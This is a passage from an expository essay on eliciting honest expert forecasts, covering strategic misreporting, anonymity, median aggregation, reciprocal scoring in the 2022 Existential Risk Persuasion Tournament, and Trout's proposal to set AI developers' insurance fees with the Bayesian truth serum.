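The landowner doesn't mind if everyone knows she reported 90%, so long as the city builds nothing. The laboratory employee may instead worry about how her managers will react when they read her answer, even if no government ever responds to it. The theorems apply to the landowner's case, but some of the advice drawn from them is wrong for the employee.

Wüthrich and colleagues suggest recruiting more experts to reduce manipulation without a bigger budget. In a larger panel, the landowner's payment and her influence on the decision both shrink, so her best report stays six points too low, but it does less damage because it is a smaller part of the average. This doesn't work as well for an expert whose employer penalizes her for each point she reports, because her payment shrinks while the penalty stays the same. Suppose each point costs her $100 at work. With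 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, she shades her report by 12 percentage points. With 100 experts and the same budget, she would shade it by 60 points if the scale left room for that.

Recruiting more experts also fails when the recruits have stakes of their own. The theorem uses the total of the experts' stakes divided by the number of experts, which is their average stake. If every expert owned land like the first one's, they would all report six points too low, and the city would spend $6 million too little no matter how many experts it asked.

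The result on bribes depends on whether the company can see the expert's report. In the model, the company can only promise her a share of the city's total spending. To raise her report by one percentage point, it must offer her $1 for every $6,000 the city spends, which comes to at least $5,000. The extra point adds $50,000 to the spending and $2,500 to the company's profit, so the bribe isn't worth paying. But if the company can read her report and has a good idea of what she would otherwise have said, it can pay her only for the change. Shading by one point costs her about $4 in expected payment, so the company could offer her $10 and still make nearly $2,500.

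An employer is often in this position. A manager who has worked with an expert for years usually knows what the expert thinks, and can reward a tactful answer without putting anything in writing.

### Hiding who said what

Anonymity removes much of the laboratory employee's reason to shade her forecast, because her employer can't reward or punish her for a forecast it can't trace. It also costs far less than outbidding the employer. Anonymity helps against bribes too, since a company that can't see individual reports has to pay for results, as in the model. Hewlett-Packard hid its finance managers' names from the administrators of its forecasts for much the same reason.

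Removing the names from a published table may not protect an expert. If she is the only person from her laboratory on a panel of twelve, colleagues may recognise her from the reasons she gives. If the organiser also funds her, the person whose opinion matters most to her will still see her answers, so somebody else should collect them.

The expert must also be unable to prove what she said. Otherwise an employer can ask to see her answer, and a refusal will look bad. With a logarithmic payment, anyone who knows the payment and the outcome can calculate her report. If the accident doesn't happen and her payment, at $100 per unit of log score, is $10.54 below the fixed fee, she must have reported 10%. Paying her in chances of a prize reveals much less, because an employer who sees the payment learns only whether she won.

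Anonymity doesn't remove an expert's stake in the decision. The landowner still wants the barriers cancelled, and she may find it easier to exaggerate when nobody can ask her about it later. An anonymous employee can still shade her answer out of loyalty or to help her employer.

Anonymity also removes the career incentive to be accurate. Hong and Kubik's analysts had better career prospects if their forecasts were accurate, and they would have lost that reason to work hard if nobody could identify them. This matters less for a forecast about the distant future, which may not be settled until the expert has retired. The organiser can keep a record of accuracy under a code name, but after enough forecasts an attentive colleague may guess whose record it is. Readers also can't check whether an alarming figure came from someone with funding to protect, so they have to trust the organiser's description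 of the panel.

### Limiting one person's pull

An organiser can also accept that some experts will shade their reports, and combine the reports in a way that limits the effect of the shading. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, look for rules that do this without payment, for events such as volcanic eruptions and irreversible global warming. The outcomes of such events may be too distant or too terrible for an organiser to pay the experts afterwards.

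The simplest such rule is the median. Suppose five experts put the chance of an eruption at 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 40%. The median is 8% and the average is 14%. If the most worried expert raises her report from 40% to 100%, the average rises to 26% and the median stays at 8%. The expert who reports 15% can't raise the median either. She can only lower it, which she doesn't want to do, by reporting less than 8%.

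Laraki and Varloot extend this to experts who give probabilities for a whole scale of outcomes, such as eruptions of increasing size. For each size, the organiser takes the median of the experts' probabilities that the eruption will be no larger. Misreporting then cannot help an expert move the group's probability for any size closer to the one she wants, even if nobody knows in advance which size will matter. They call this level-strategyproofness.

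The guarantee is about what an expert wants the group's answer to be, which may not be what she believes. A scientist who wants the group's figure to match her own estimate can safely report that estimate. One who believes 8% but wants the authorities to see 1% will report 1%, and the rule gives her no reason not to. If 8% would have been the median, her report lowers it to 5%, the next figure down. The rule limits how far she can move the result but doesn't reveal her belief. It also doesn't change the laboratory employee's reasons for shading, since her managers read her report and not just the median.

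For small misreports, the median can be easier to manipulate than the average. With five experts, each point by which the middle one shades her report moves the median by a full point, as long as she stays between her two neighbours, but moves the average by only a fifth of a point. On Wüthrich and colleagues' measure, a decision that follows the median is therefore more sensitive than one that follows the average. The median is better if the organiser fears a few wild exaggerations, and the average is better if he expects slight shading from people near the middle.

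Neither works well when most of the panel has the same stake. If three of the five experts want a figure near zero, the median will be near zero. An organiser can guard against this only by inviting experts with different interests, which requires knowing something about those interests.

The median also doesn't use much of the information in the reports. It would still be 8% if the two highest reports were 9% and 10%, even though the group would be less worried. Laraki and Varloot similarly object that when the experts' views can be ranked from low to high, the result is just one expert's view. They prefer the proportional-cumulative rule, which gives each expert a share of the result when all of them are certain of different outcomes. With equal weights, this rule is equivalent to adding artificial reports spaced evenly from zero to 100% and taking the median of all the reports, real and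 artificial. It gives the same protection against misreporting as the ordinary median.

It is a poor choice for rare events, though. With five experts, the artificial reports are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Adding them to the five eruption estimates gives a median of 20%, higher than four of those estimates. If all five experts had reported less than 20%, the rule would have returned the highest report, so a single nervous or self-interested expert could have raised the result to 20%. More experts would lower that limit, but with 20 it would still be 5%.

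A compromise is to cap each report before averaging. Wüthrich and colleagues show that their upper limit on manipulation shrinks in proportion to the width of the range left after capping. If an organiser treats every report above 20% as 20%, no member of a 20-person panel can move the average by more than one percentage point. With the five eruption estimates, the cap lowers the average from 14% to 10%. This improves the average if the expert who said 40% was exaggerating, but capping her report is a mistake if she was the only one who had inspected the volcano.

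## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

It is hard to pay people for good forecasts of human extinction, because a scoring rule can't be applied until the outcome is known, and no forecaster would be alive to be paid if extinction happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tried to address this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded some of their long-range answers by comparing them with other participants' answers.

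### Why scoring rules fail for extinction

A forecaster who gave a probability for 2100 in 2022 would have to wait 78 years for her score. At 3% interest, a promise of $100 that far ahead is worth about $10 today, and she probably won't live to collect it. The organiser can therefore offer her very little incentive to resist any reasons she has to shade her answer, although the delay itself isn't one of them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that forecasters in this field get slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome.

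Extinction also changes what the payment is worth. Suppose an expert believes an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, and a dollar would be worth one-tenth as much to her afterwards. If the organiser pays her the logarithmic score, and the sums are small relative to her wealth, she chooses her report r to maximise:

0.1 × 0.1 × ln r + 0.9 × ln(1 − r)

This is largest when r is 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or 1.1%. If money would be worth nothing to her, the first term disappears and she does best by reporting zero. As with the lottery payment, her best report has the odds she believes, multiplied by the relative value of the payment if the event happens:

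| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with its value otherwise | Best report for a belief of 10% | Best report for a belief of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| The same | 10% | 1% |
| Nine-tenths | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| One-tenth | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

The tournament's organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Most people could survive such an event. If about 10% died, the expert was as likely to die as anyone else, and money kept its value for the survivors, a dollar would be worth nine-tenths as much to her on average, so she would hardly shade her answer. If the survivors were poor, a dollar might matter more to them, and she would report too high a figure. The case is much clearer for AI extinction, which the organisers defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000. Her chance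 of being among the survivors would be less than one in a million, so her best report is practically zero.

This is the kind of outcome stake that Kadane and colleagues analysed, in a result Kadane first published with Robert Winkler in 1988. Neither paying experts in chances of a prize nor recruiting risk-neutral experts removes the stake, because experts couldn't use a prize or money after extinction.

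### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting each other. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Members of each team share research and arguments with each other, then each submits a forecast. The organiser reduces each forecaster's pay in proportion to the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. If the deduction is $1 per squared percentage point, a forecaster who answers 5% when the other team's median is 3% loses $4.

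Forecasters are all paid soon after the forecasts close, whether or not humanity later survives, so the value of a dollar after a catastrophe no longer affects what they should report. But a forecaster now does best by reporting what she expects the other team to say, which matches her own belief only under certain conditions.

Karger and colleagues look for those conditions by imagining Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. It is an equilibrium for all three to give any one of these answers, including zero. But suppose Anna always does the serious work, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob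 and Charlie can then win only by finding that answer too.

Serious work on AI risk probably doesn't lead everyone to the same answer. Bob may be sure that Anna has worked hard and still not know whether she reached 0.4% or 3%. His best forecast of her answer then depends on what he knows about her.

Karger and colleagues also give a formal model in which forecasters care somewhat about the truth for its own sake. Write q for a forecaster's own estimate, m for the average she expects from the others, α for the importance she attaches to being right, and π for the size of the prize. Her best report is:

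(αq + πm) ÷ (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster has only her own unbiased evidence, so she has no reason to expect the others' forecasts to be higher or lower than hers. That makes m equal to q, and she reports q. A larger prize also gives her a reason to work harder, since better evidence brings her forecast closer to the others' as well as to the truth.

Real forecasters have often read the same sources. Suppose everyone knows of a survey that puts a risk at 10%, but one forecaster has private evidence that lowers her estimate to 4%. If she expects the others to stay at 10%, and the prize matters three times as much to her as being right, she reports 8.5%. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen, who showed that a similar two-person game elicits only what both people know.

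The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it, so she should use it in her forecast. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for confidential test results seen by an employee of an AI laboratory, because outsiders have almost no chance of finding them, however many there are. The employee would therefore be paid to leave out the evidence that the organiser most wants from her.

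The scheme has other weak points. Forecasters may think the other team is biased and copy the expected bias, which is why Karger and colleagues want people with good track records. To counter laziness, they suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges evaluate the arguments. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organiser should hide who is on which team or use more than two teams.

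### Tests on films, oil prices and Covid-19

The field test on Australian films that included pari-mutuel betting also included a version of this idea, a game called Guess of Guesses in which participants tried to predict one another's predictions of a film's opening revenue. Karger and colleagues point out that the study had only 167 participants and no control group, so it can't show whether people forecast better this way than when an organiser asks them directly.

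Karger and colleagues' own validation study was much larger. In June 2021 they recruited people through Prolific, an online service for survey research, and asked them to forecast the values of ten quantities on 30 June, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. After exclusions, they randomly assigned the remaining 1,284 people to three groups. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. They told another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had placed in the top 2% of earlier forecasting tournaments. In the third group, the prizes went to people chosen at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions, with prizes for accuracy.

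| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the random-prize group's average, so lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on people's best guesses. It did slightly worse (p = 0.03) when the comparison included the percentiles people gave to show their uncertainty. The second result matters more for estimating the chance of a rare event.

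Both scored groups clearly beat the unscored one, but not necessarily because of how the prizes worked. Karger and colleagues asked the unscored group to answer as they would when talking with friends. They told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate, and that the best way to win was therefore to be as accurate as possible. Participants may have followed that advice without thinking about the superforecasters. The questions, such as one about the temperature in Sydney, also had public data behind them, and no participant's career depended on the answers.

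A second study used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could never be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths were too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams' agreement therefore did not mean that they were right, and reciprocal scoring would have given them good scores for sharing the same mistake.

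After that study, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always given their exact beliefs, while seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average. Seven also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. The forecasters had been selected for their skill and had no obvious outside interest in the answers.

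### Four months of argument about AI

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields related to the risks. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they saw the arguments of another team.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, describes the rewards. Participants could earn money for persuading others, for correctly predicting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, and for guessing what other people would guess. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Unlike in the earlier studies, each forecaster gave her own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Reciprocal scoring rewarded only her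 predictions of other people, while the published medians come from the forecasters' own probabilities:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure is nearly six times higher than the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times higher for extinction. Some of the gap reflects different expectations about when very capable AI will arrive. In a separate survey, the superforecasters put extinction at 0.225%, and at 1% if AI with roughly human-level or transformative abilities arrives by 2070. Even the higher estimate is only a third of the experts' unconditional figure. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

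Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the payments for persuasion. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the discussion had achieved most of what it could within a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

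Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that such stubbornness would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, with little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues take both findings as support for their explanation. But people who honestly expect AI to become dangerous only after several more decades of progress would also give extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

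### Why good guessers gave lower estimates

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth at this, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Some readers see this as a reason to trust the lower figures, since someone who predicts other people well may also be a better judge of the world.

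The scoring could produce part of this pattern. Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees with her. The median is 1%. At $1 for each squared percentage point of error, the two lowest forecasters lose 81 cents and 36 cents, while the two highest lose $16 and $361. The low forecasters appear much better at predicting other people's answers, although all five used the same crude method. When the median is close to zero, only forecasters above it can miss it by much.

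Forecasters who were good at predicting other people's forecasts also tended to be more accurate on short-range questions. That would be a better reason to trust them about the long run if accuracy carried over, but the first batch of results gives little sign that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the 172 questions, all of which had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks such as AI extinction were all close to zero.

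The groups did differ on AI progress, which both had underestimated. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
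| AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This favours the experts, but less than four independent results would, because all four reflect the same surprise about the speed of AI progress. The experts also seem to have expected faster technological change generally. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on carbon capture. Being right about how fast AI improves also doesn't make someone right about whether it will kill people.

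The 38 questions may also be too easy to show who the best judges are. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

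### Guessing the consensus, and low effort

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing, so one worry is that it rewards them for repeating the conventional answer. The usual reply is that the accurate answer is a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to match each other without talking. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* puts the argument, if all the forecasters expect each other to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the stable one to choose.

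That reply is convincing for tomorrow's temperature, where good forecasters can see that they have converged on something. But for AI extinction, forecasters could converge just as well on a conspicuous number. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% as the most alarming respectable view and didn't want to look even crazier by going higher. If he was right, these forecasters shaded their answers down to protect their reputation among the other participants. But he was only guessing, and the median expert's estimate was well below 10% anyway.

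The tournament avoided the most direct form of the problem by asking forecasters for their own probability separately from their prediction of what others would say. Someone who believed 22% could give that as her own probability, predict that everyone else would say 1%, and collect the full reward if her prediction was correct. But she then had no incentive to think hard about the 22% or to report it truthfully. Alexander accepted this in *The Extinction Tournament*, arguing that without incentives in either direction, at some point one has to trust reasonable people with good records to be honest. That seems fair for a superforecaster with no connection to AI, but the argument is weaker for experts who work in the field, because their careers might bias them, although critics disagree about which way.

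Several participants later complained that others had made little effort. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that its quality was barely above that of ordinary internet users. He also said the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, though he didn't think he was one. Another saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one forecaster estimate that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future.

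Because the published figures are medians, a few absurd answers hardly affect them. The results on the resolved questions are also reassuring. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on accuracy. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly another standard deviation.

Neither point fully answers the complaint. The comparison with the public uses questions that resolved within three years, and participants expected someone to check those answers. They had less reason to work on a probability for 2100. A median also offers little protection against lazy copying. If half the forecasters adopt a figure from the reading list, the median will probably be close to it, and their agreement will look like independent support.

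### What happens to a reporting stake

Reciprocal scoring deals with outcome stakes by paying forecasters before the outcome is known. It does not stop an employer or funder from rewarding particular answers. If many forecasters have the same reporting stake, it can be worse than ordinary scoring.

Suppose an employee of an AI laboratory believes that the chance of human extinction from AI is 5%, and expects each percentage point she reports to cost her $4 at work. She also dislikes misreporting, as if she paid $1 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between her report and her belief. The organiser's scoring adds a penalty of $3 times the square of the gap between her report and the answer it is scored against. If the organiser could score her against the truth, she would report 4.5%. Reciprocal scoring gives the same result if she expects the other team to have no stake and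 to answer 5%.

If everyone on both teams has the same belief and the same stake, and she expects the others to report 4.5%, her best report is about 4.1%. The others will have made the same calculation, so she should go lower again. This stops at 3%, where all the reports match and the prize gives nobody a reason to move in either direction. Only their dislike of misreporting keeps them from going lower. Doubling the prize would not change their reports, whereas under ordinary scoring it would reduce the shading.

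Asking for separate answers, as the 2022 tournament did, doesn't solve this problem. No prize depends on the employee's own probability, so she shades it to 3% even if nobody else has a stake.

An organiser could instead score people with careers in AI against a panel with no connection to the field. This stops the downward spiral, but it also rewards the employee for moving her answer toward the outsiders'. If she believes 5% and expects the panel to say 1%, her best report is 2% without her stake and 1.5% with it. The scoring then accounts for 3 of the 3.5 percentage points between her belief and her report, and her fear of her employer accounts for the other 0.5.

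## A truth serum for setting AI developers' insurance fees

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that a government insure AI developers against catastrophes and charge them risk-based fees. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, who would pay lower fees if the estimate were low. To encourage honest answers, he proposes using the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. As with reciprocal scoring, respondents can be paid soon after they answer, without waiting for a catastrophe.

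### Fees for a risk that nobody can insure

If an AI system killed millions of people, neither its developer nor its insurer could pay the damages. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award punitive damages when AI causes a smaller harm of a kind that tends to accompany a much larger risk. Trout objects that this might be unconstitutional, that courts would have to guess which small harms indicate a risk of large ones, and that developers might choose to invest in good lawyers instead of safety.

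Trout would have the government collect money from AI developers in advance, as it does from nuclear power plants, but he wants the AI fees to depend on the risk. The government set the nuclear fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

His programme would be mandatory for anyone who trains a model above a certain amount of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. About once a year, experts would estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause each disaster within a given time. Their answers would set the scale of fees until the next survey, and developers would pay a fee for each training run. The government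 would spend the money on AI programmes in the public interest. One of these would top up developers' own contributions to safety research, adding more to projects that many developers support.

If the fee equals the expected damage, the developer pays $1 billion for a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster and $2 billion for a 0.2% chance.

Trout chose a survey because developers know things about their systems that an agency would struggle to find out by inspection. A developer could also let its private test results influence its estimate without revealing them. He added incentives because developers have a reason to give low answers and the other experts may not bother to think.

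The survey may not reward careful developers as well as he hopes. His sample question asks about any AI trained with a given amount of compute. Two companies that use the same amount would pay the same fee even if only one spends heavily on safety, which is the fault he finds with the nuclear programme. He also mentions individualised fees, but those would require questions about each company.

### How the serum scores an answer

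The economist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent picks one of several answers and predicts what percentage of respondents will pick each. Her score has two parts:

Score = ln(x_k ÷ ȳ_k) + α × (the sum over all answers j of x_j × ln(y_j ÷ x_j))

In the first part, k is the answer she picked, x_k is the share of respondents who picked it, and ȳ_k is the average share they predicted. The average is geometric, so the organiser averages the logarithms of the predictions. The second part scores her own predictions, y_j, against the actual shares. It is zero if she predicts them perfectly and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

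Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of some disaster is above 10%. Everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes earn ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.41, and those who said no earn ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or −0.13. If α is 1, everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction, and the panel's scores add up to zero.

The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) illustrates this with taxpayers who exaggerate their deductions. These taxpayers expect exaggeration to be more common than honest taxpayers do, and they know that honest taxpayers will predict less of it. They therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, so "yes, I exaggerate" seems to them the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Honest taxpayers reason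 the same way about "no".

The same argument can be put in numbers for the disaster question. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that either a tenth or half of the panel believes the answer is yes, and that these are equally likely. An expert who believes yes herself now thinks that half is much more likely, and expects 43% of the panel to agree with her. An expert who believes no expects only 24% to believe yes. If everyone else is honest, these are their expected scores for each answer:

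| Expert's belief | Share she expects to say yes | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 43% | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| No | 24% | −0.45 | 0.03 |

Both experts do best by telling the truth, although the first still expects to be in the minority. A rule that paid for the most popular answer would have led her to say no.

If all the experts share a mistaken theory of AI risk, though, the government will collect honest answers and still charge the wrong fee.

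### A few dozen experts who know one another

Prelec's proof requires respondents to start with the same view of how opinions are distributed, and to update it using only their own opinion. Two people who give the same answer should then make identical predictions. Weaver and Prelec doubt that this is ever quite true. In practice, the rule mainly requires that people who hold an opinion think it more common than other people do. Psychologists have found this pattern in dozens of studies, and the participants most worried about AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament showed it too.

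But experts who know one another have better evidence of how others will answer than their own opinion. A researcher who believes the answer is yes may have heard all her colleagues say no. If she expects fewer people to say yes than the average respondent predicts, she does better by lying and saying no.

Public information also weakens the incentive to answer honestly. If everyone has read that 30% of experts believe yes, everyone will predict 30%. If 30% then say yes, both answers score zero, so an honest answer scores no better than a dishonest one. Trout would therefore ban participants from polling experts just before the official survey. But last year's official survey would provide much the same information, and even if the government kept the results secret, people could estimate them fairly well from the fees. Experts' opinions may change over a year, so their predictions would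 still differ somewhat.

The proof also requires so many respondents that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. On a panel of 30, an expert who joins two others in saying yes raises the share from 6.7% to 10%, which adds 0.41 to the score for that answer, more than she would gain by honesty in the table above. The organiser can solve this by leaving out each expert's own answer when calculating her score, but with so few people the scores for rare answers will still depend heavily on chance.

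Coordination is harder to prevent. Suppose six of the 30 honestly say yes and everyone predicts 20%, so both answers score zero. If three friends who believe no agree to say yes, they raise its share to 30% and earn 0.41 each. The organiser would see the same figures as in the first example, where everybody was honest. Trout would fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers modest rewards. These measures might deter a written agreement between companies, but they're less likely to stop an informal understanding between people who meet at the same conferences and already know what the others think.

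### When a low answer saves the developer money

A developer that believes yes would pay a lower fee if the survey result were no. Trout suggests greatly increasing the payment for honesty until it outweighs this saving. In the example above, an expert who believes yes expects to earn 0.39 units more by answering honestly. If one false answer saves a developer $10 million, or 1% of a $1 billion fee, the government has to pay more than about $25 million per unit.

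The scores can add up to zero across the panel, so the total cost need not be a problem, but individual respondents would take large risks. At $25 million a unit, an honest expert who believes yes would lose about $24 million on her answer if only a tenth of the panel agreed with her. A university researcher can't pay that, and if the government covers her losses with a fixed fee, a cautious researcher may still pick the answer whose payment varies less. The government could limit the large payments to developers, who can afford the losses.

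Trout also suggests leaving out a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee. A low answer would then reduce only its competitors' fees. He sees this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers would all benefit by agreeing to give low answers but each gains by raising its rivals' fees. But this gives each developer a reason to overstate the risk instead of understating it. The same few companies would also answer the survey every year, so they might learn to keep one another's fees low without any agreement that the government could punish.

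He also wants independent experts to far outnumber developers, because honesty is guaranteed to be a respondent's best strategy only if she expects most of the others to be honest. Dishonest respondents weaken the incentive less when everyone anticipates them. Suppose a fifth of the panel are developers who say no whatever they believe. If everyone allows for this when predicting the panel's answers, an honest expert who believes yes still does 0.34 units better by saying so. If she alone has noticed, she knows that "yes" will be rarer than the others predict, and her advantage from honesty falls to 0.02.

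None of this deals with stakes other than the fee. A developer that says yes might worry that journalists, regulators or future plaintiffs will learn its answer. Anonymity would help, but Weaver and Prelec point out that it is hard to combine with payments that depend on people's answers. As with the logarithmic score, a respondent's payment can reveal her answer.

### Experiments with invented names

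Trout says the available studies are consistent with the theory, but the serum needs more tests. He cites one study, in which Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people answered 72 such questions. In the serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants won $25 each, while in the other groups the experimenters chose the winners at random. Some participants could also earn ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In a second experiment, the experimenters paid 117 students for each answer according to its score, showed them the payment immediately, and raised the reward for claiming to recognise an item to 25 cents.

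| What participants were paid for | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither honesty nor claiming | 20% | 24% |
| Claiming to recognise items | 42% | 55% |
| High truth-serum scores | 14% | 13% |
| Both claiming and high scores | 14% | 16% |

The serum almost cancelled the effect of the reward for lying, and it hardly changed how many real items people recognised. But Weaver and Prelec deliberately made it the larger incentive. In the first experiment, claiming every item would have earned the average participant another $4.17, while the serum's one-in-three chance of $25 was worth $8.33. The results support Trout's claim that a big enough payment can outweigh a reason to lie, but they don't show whether a government could afford one big enough for an AI company.

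Participants might also have been honest only because the experimenters told them that honesty would pay. To check this, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the payments without explaining them or asking for honesty. These people claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed no more than students who had received the full instructions. They learned from dozens of payments, whereas a developer would answer a few questions a year.

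In another test, 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they claimed. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those paid using the serum. In a final experiment, people voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to an American arts agency. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was real, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical with the serum added.

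Later results are less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat an earlier finding that the serum changes how people rate themselves on questionnaires. They found no significant difference between people paid according to the serum and people paid only for taking part, and counted this as a failure to replicate. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, describe findings across economics, marketing, philosophy and psychology as mixed, although large experiments with coin flips and dice rolls supported the method.

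These studies mostly asked people about themselves, and few participants had much to lose. A company asked about the risk of its own product, by contrast, may have no settled view, and the employee who fills in the survey may be thinking about her job. Weaver and Prelec warn that even large payments might not be enough to elicit honest answers that carry a social stigma, and an AI developer may be similarly reluctant to admit that its product could kill millions of people.

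### Paying for reasons

The serum collects opinions without the reasons behind them, so the government can't tell whether 20 experts who say yes have 20 pieces of evidence or have all read the same report. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying experts to explain their reasoning. Experts arrive one at a time, read everything that earlier experts wrote, and give a probability and their reasons. A supervisor reads each answer and updates the forecast. Once the outcome is known, each expert earns a logarithmic score for how much her answer improved the forecast.

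Writing out reasons takes effort, and a supervisor who trusts the experts would adopt their probabilities even without reasons. The supervisor therefore has to promise in advance to ignore any report without an explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reports with reasons are then an equilibrium, provided the payments compensate the experts for the effort of writing the reasons.

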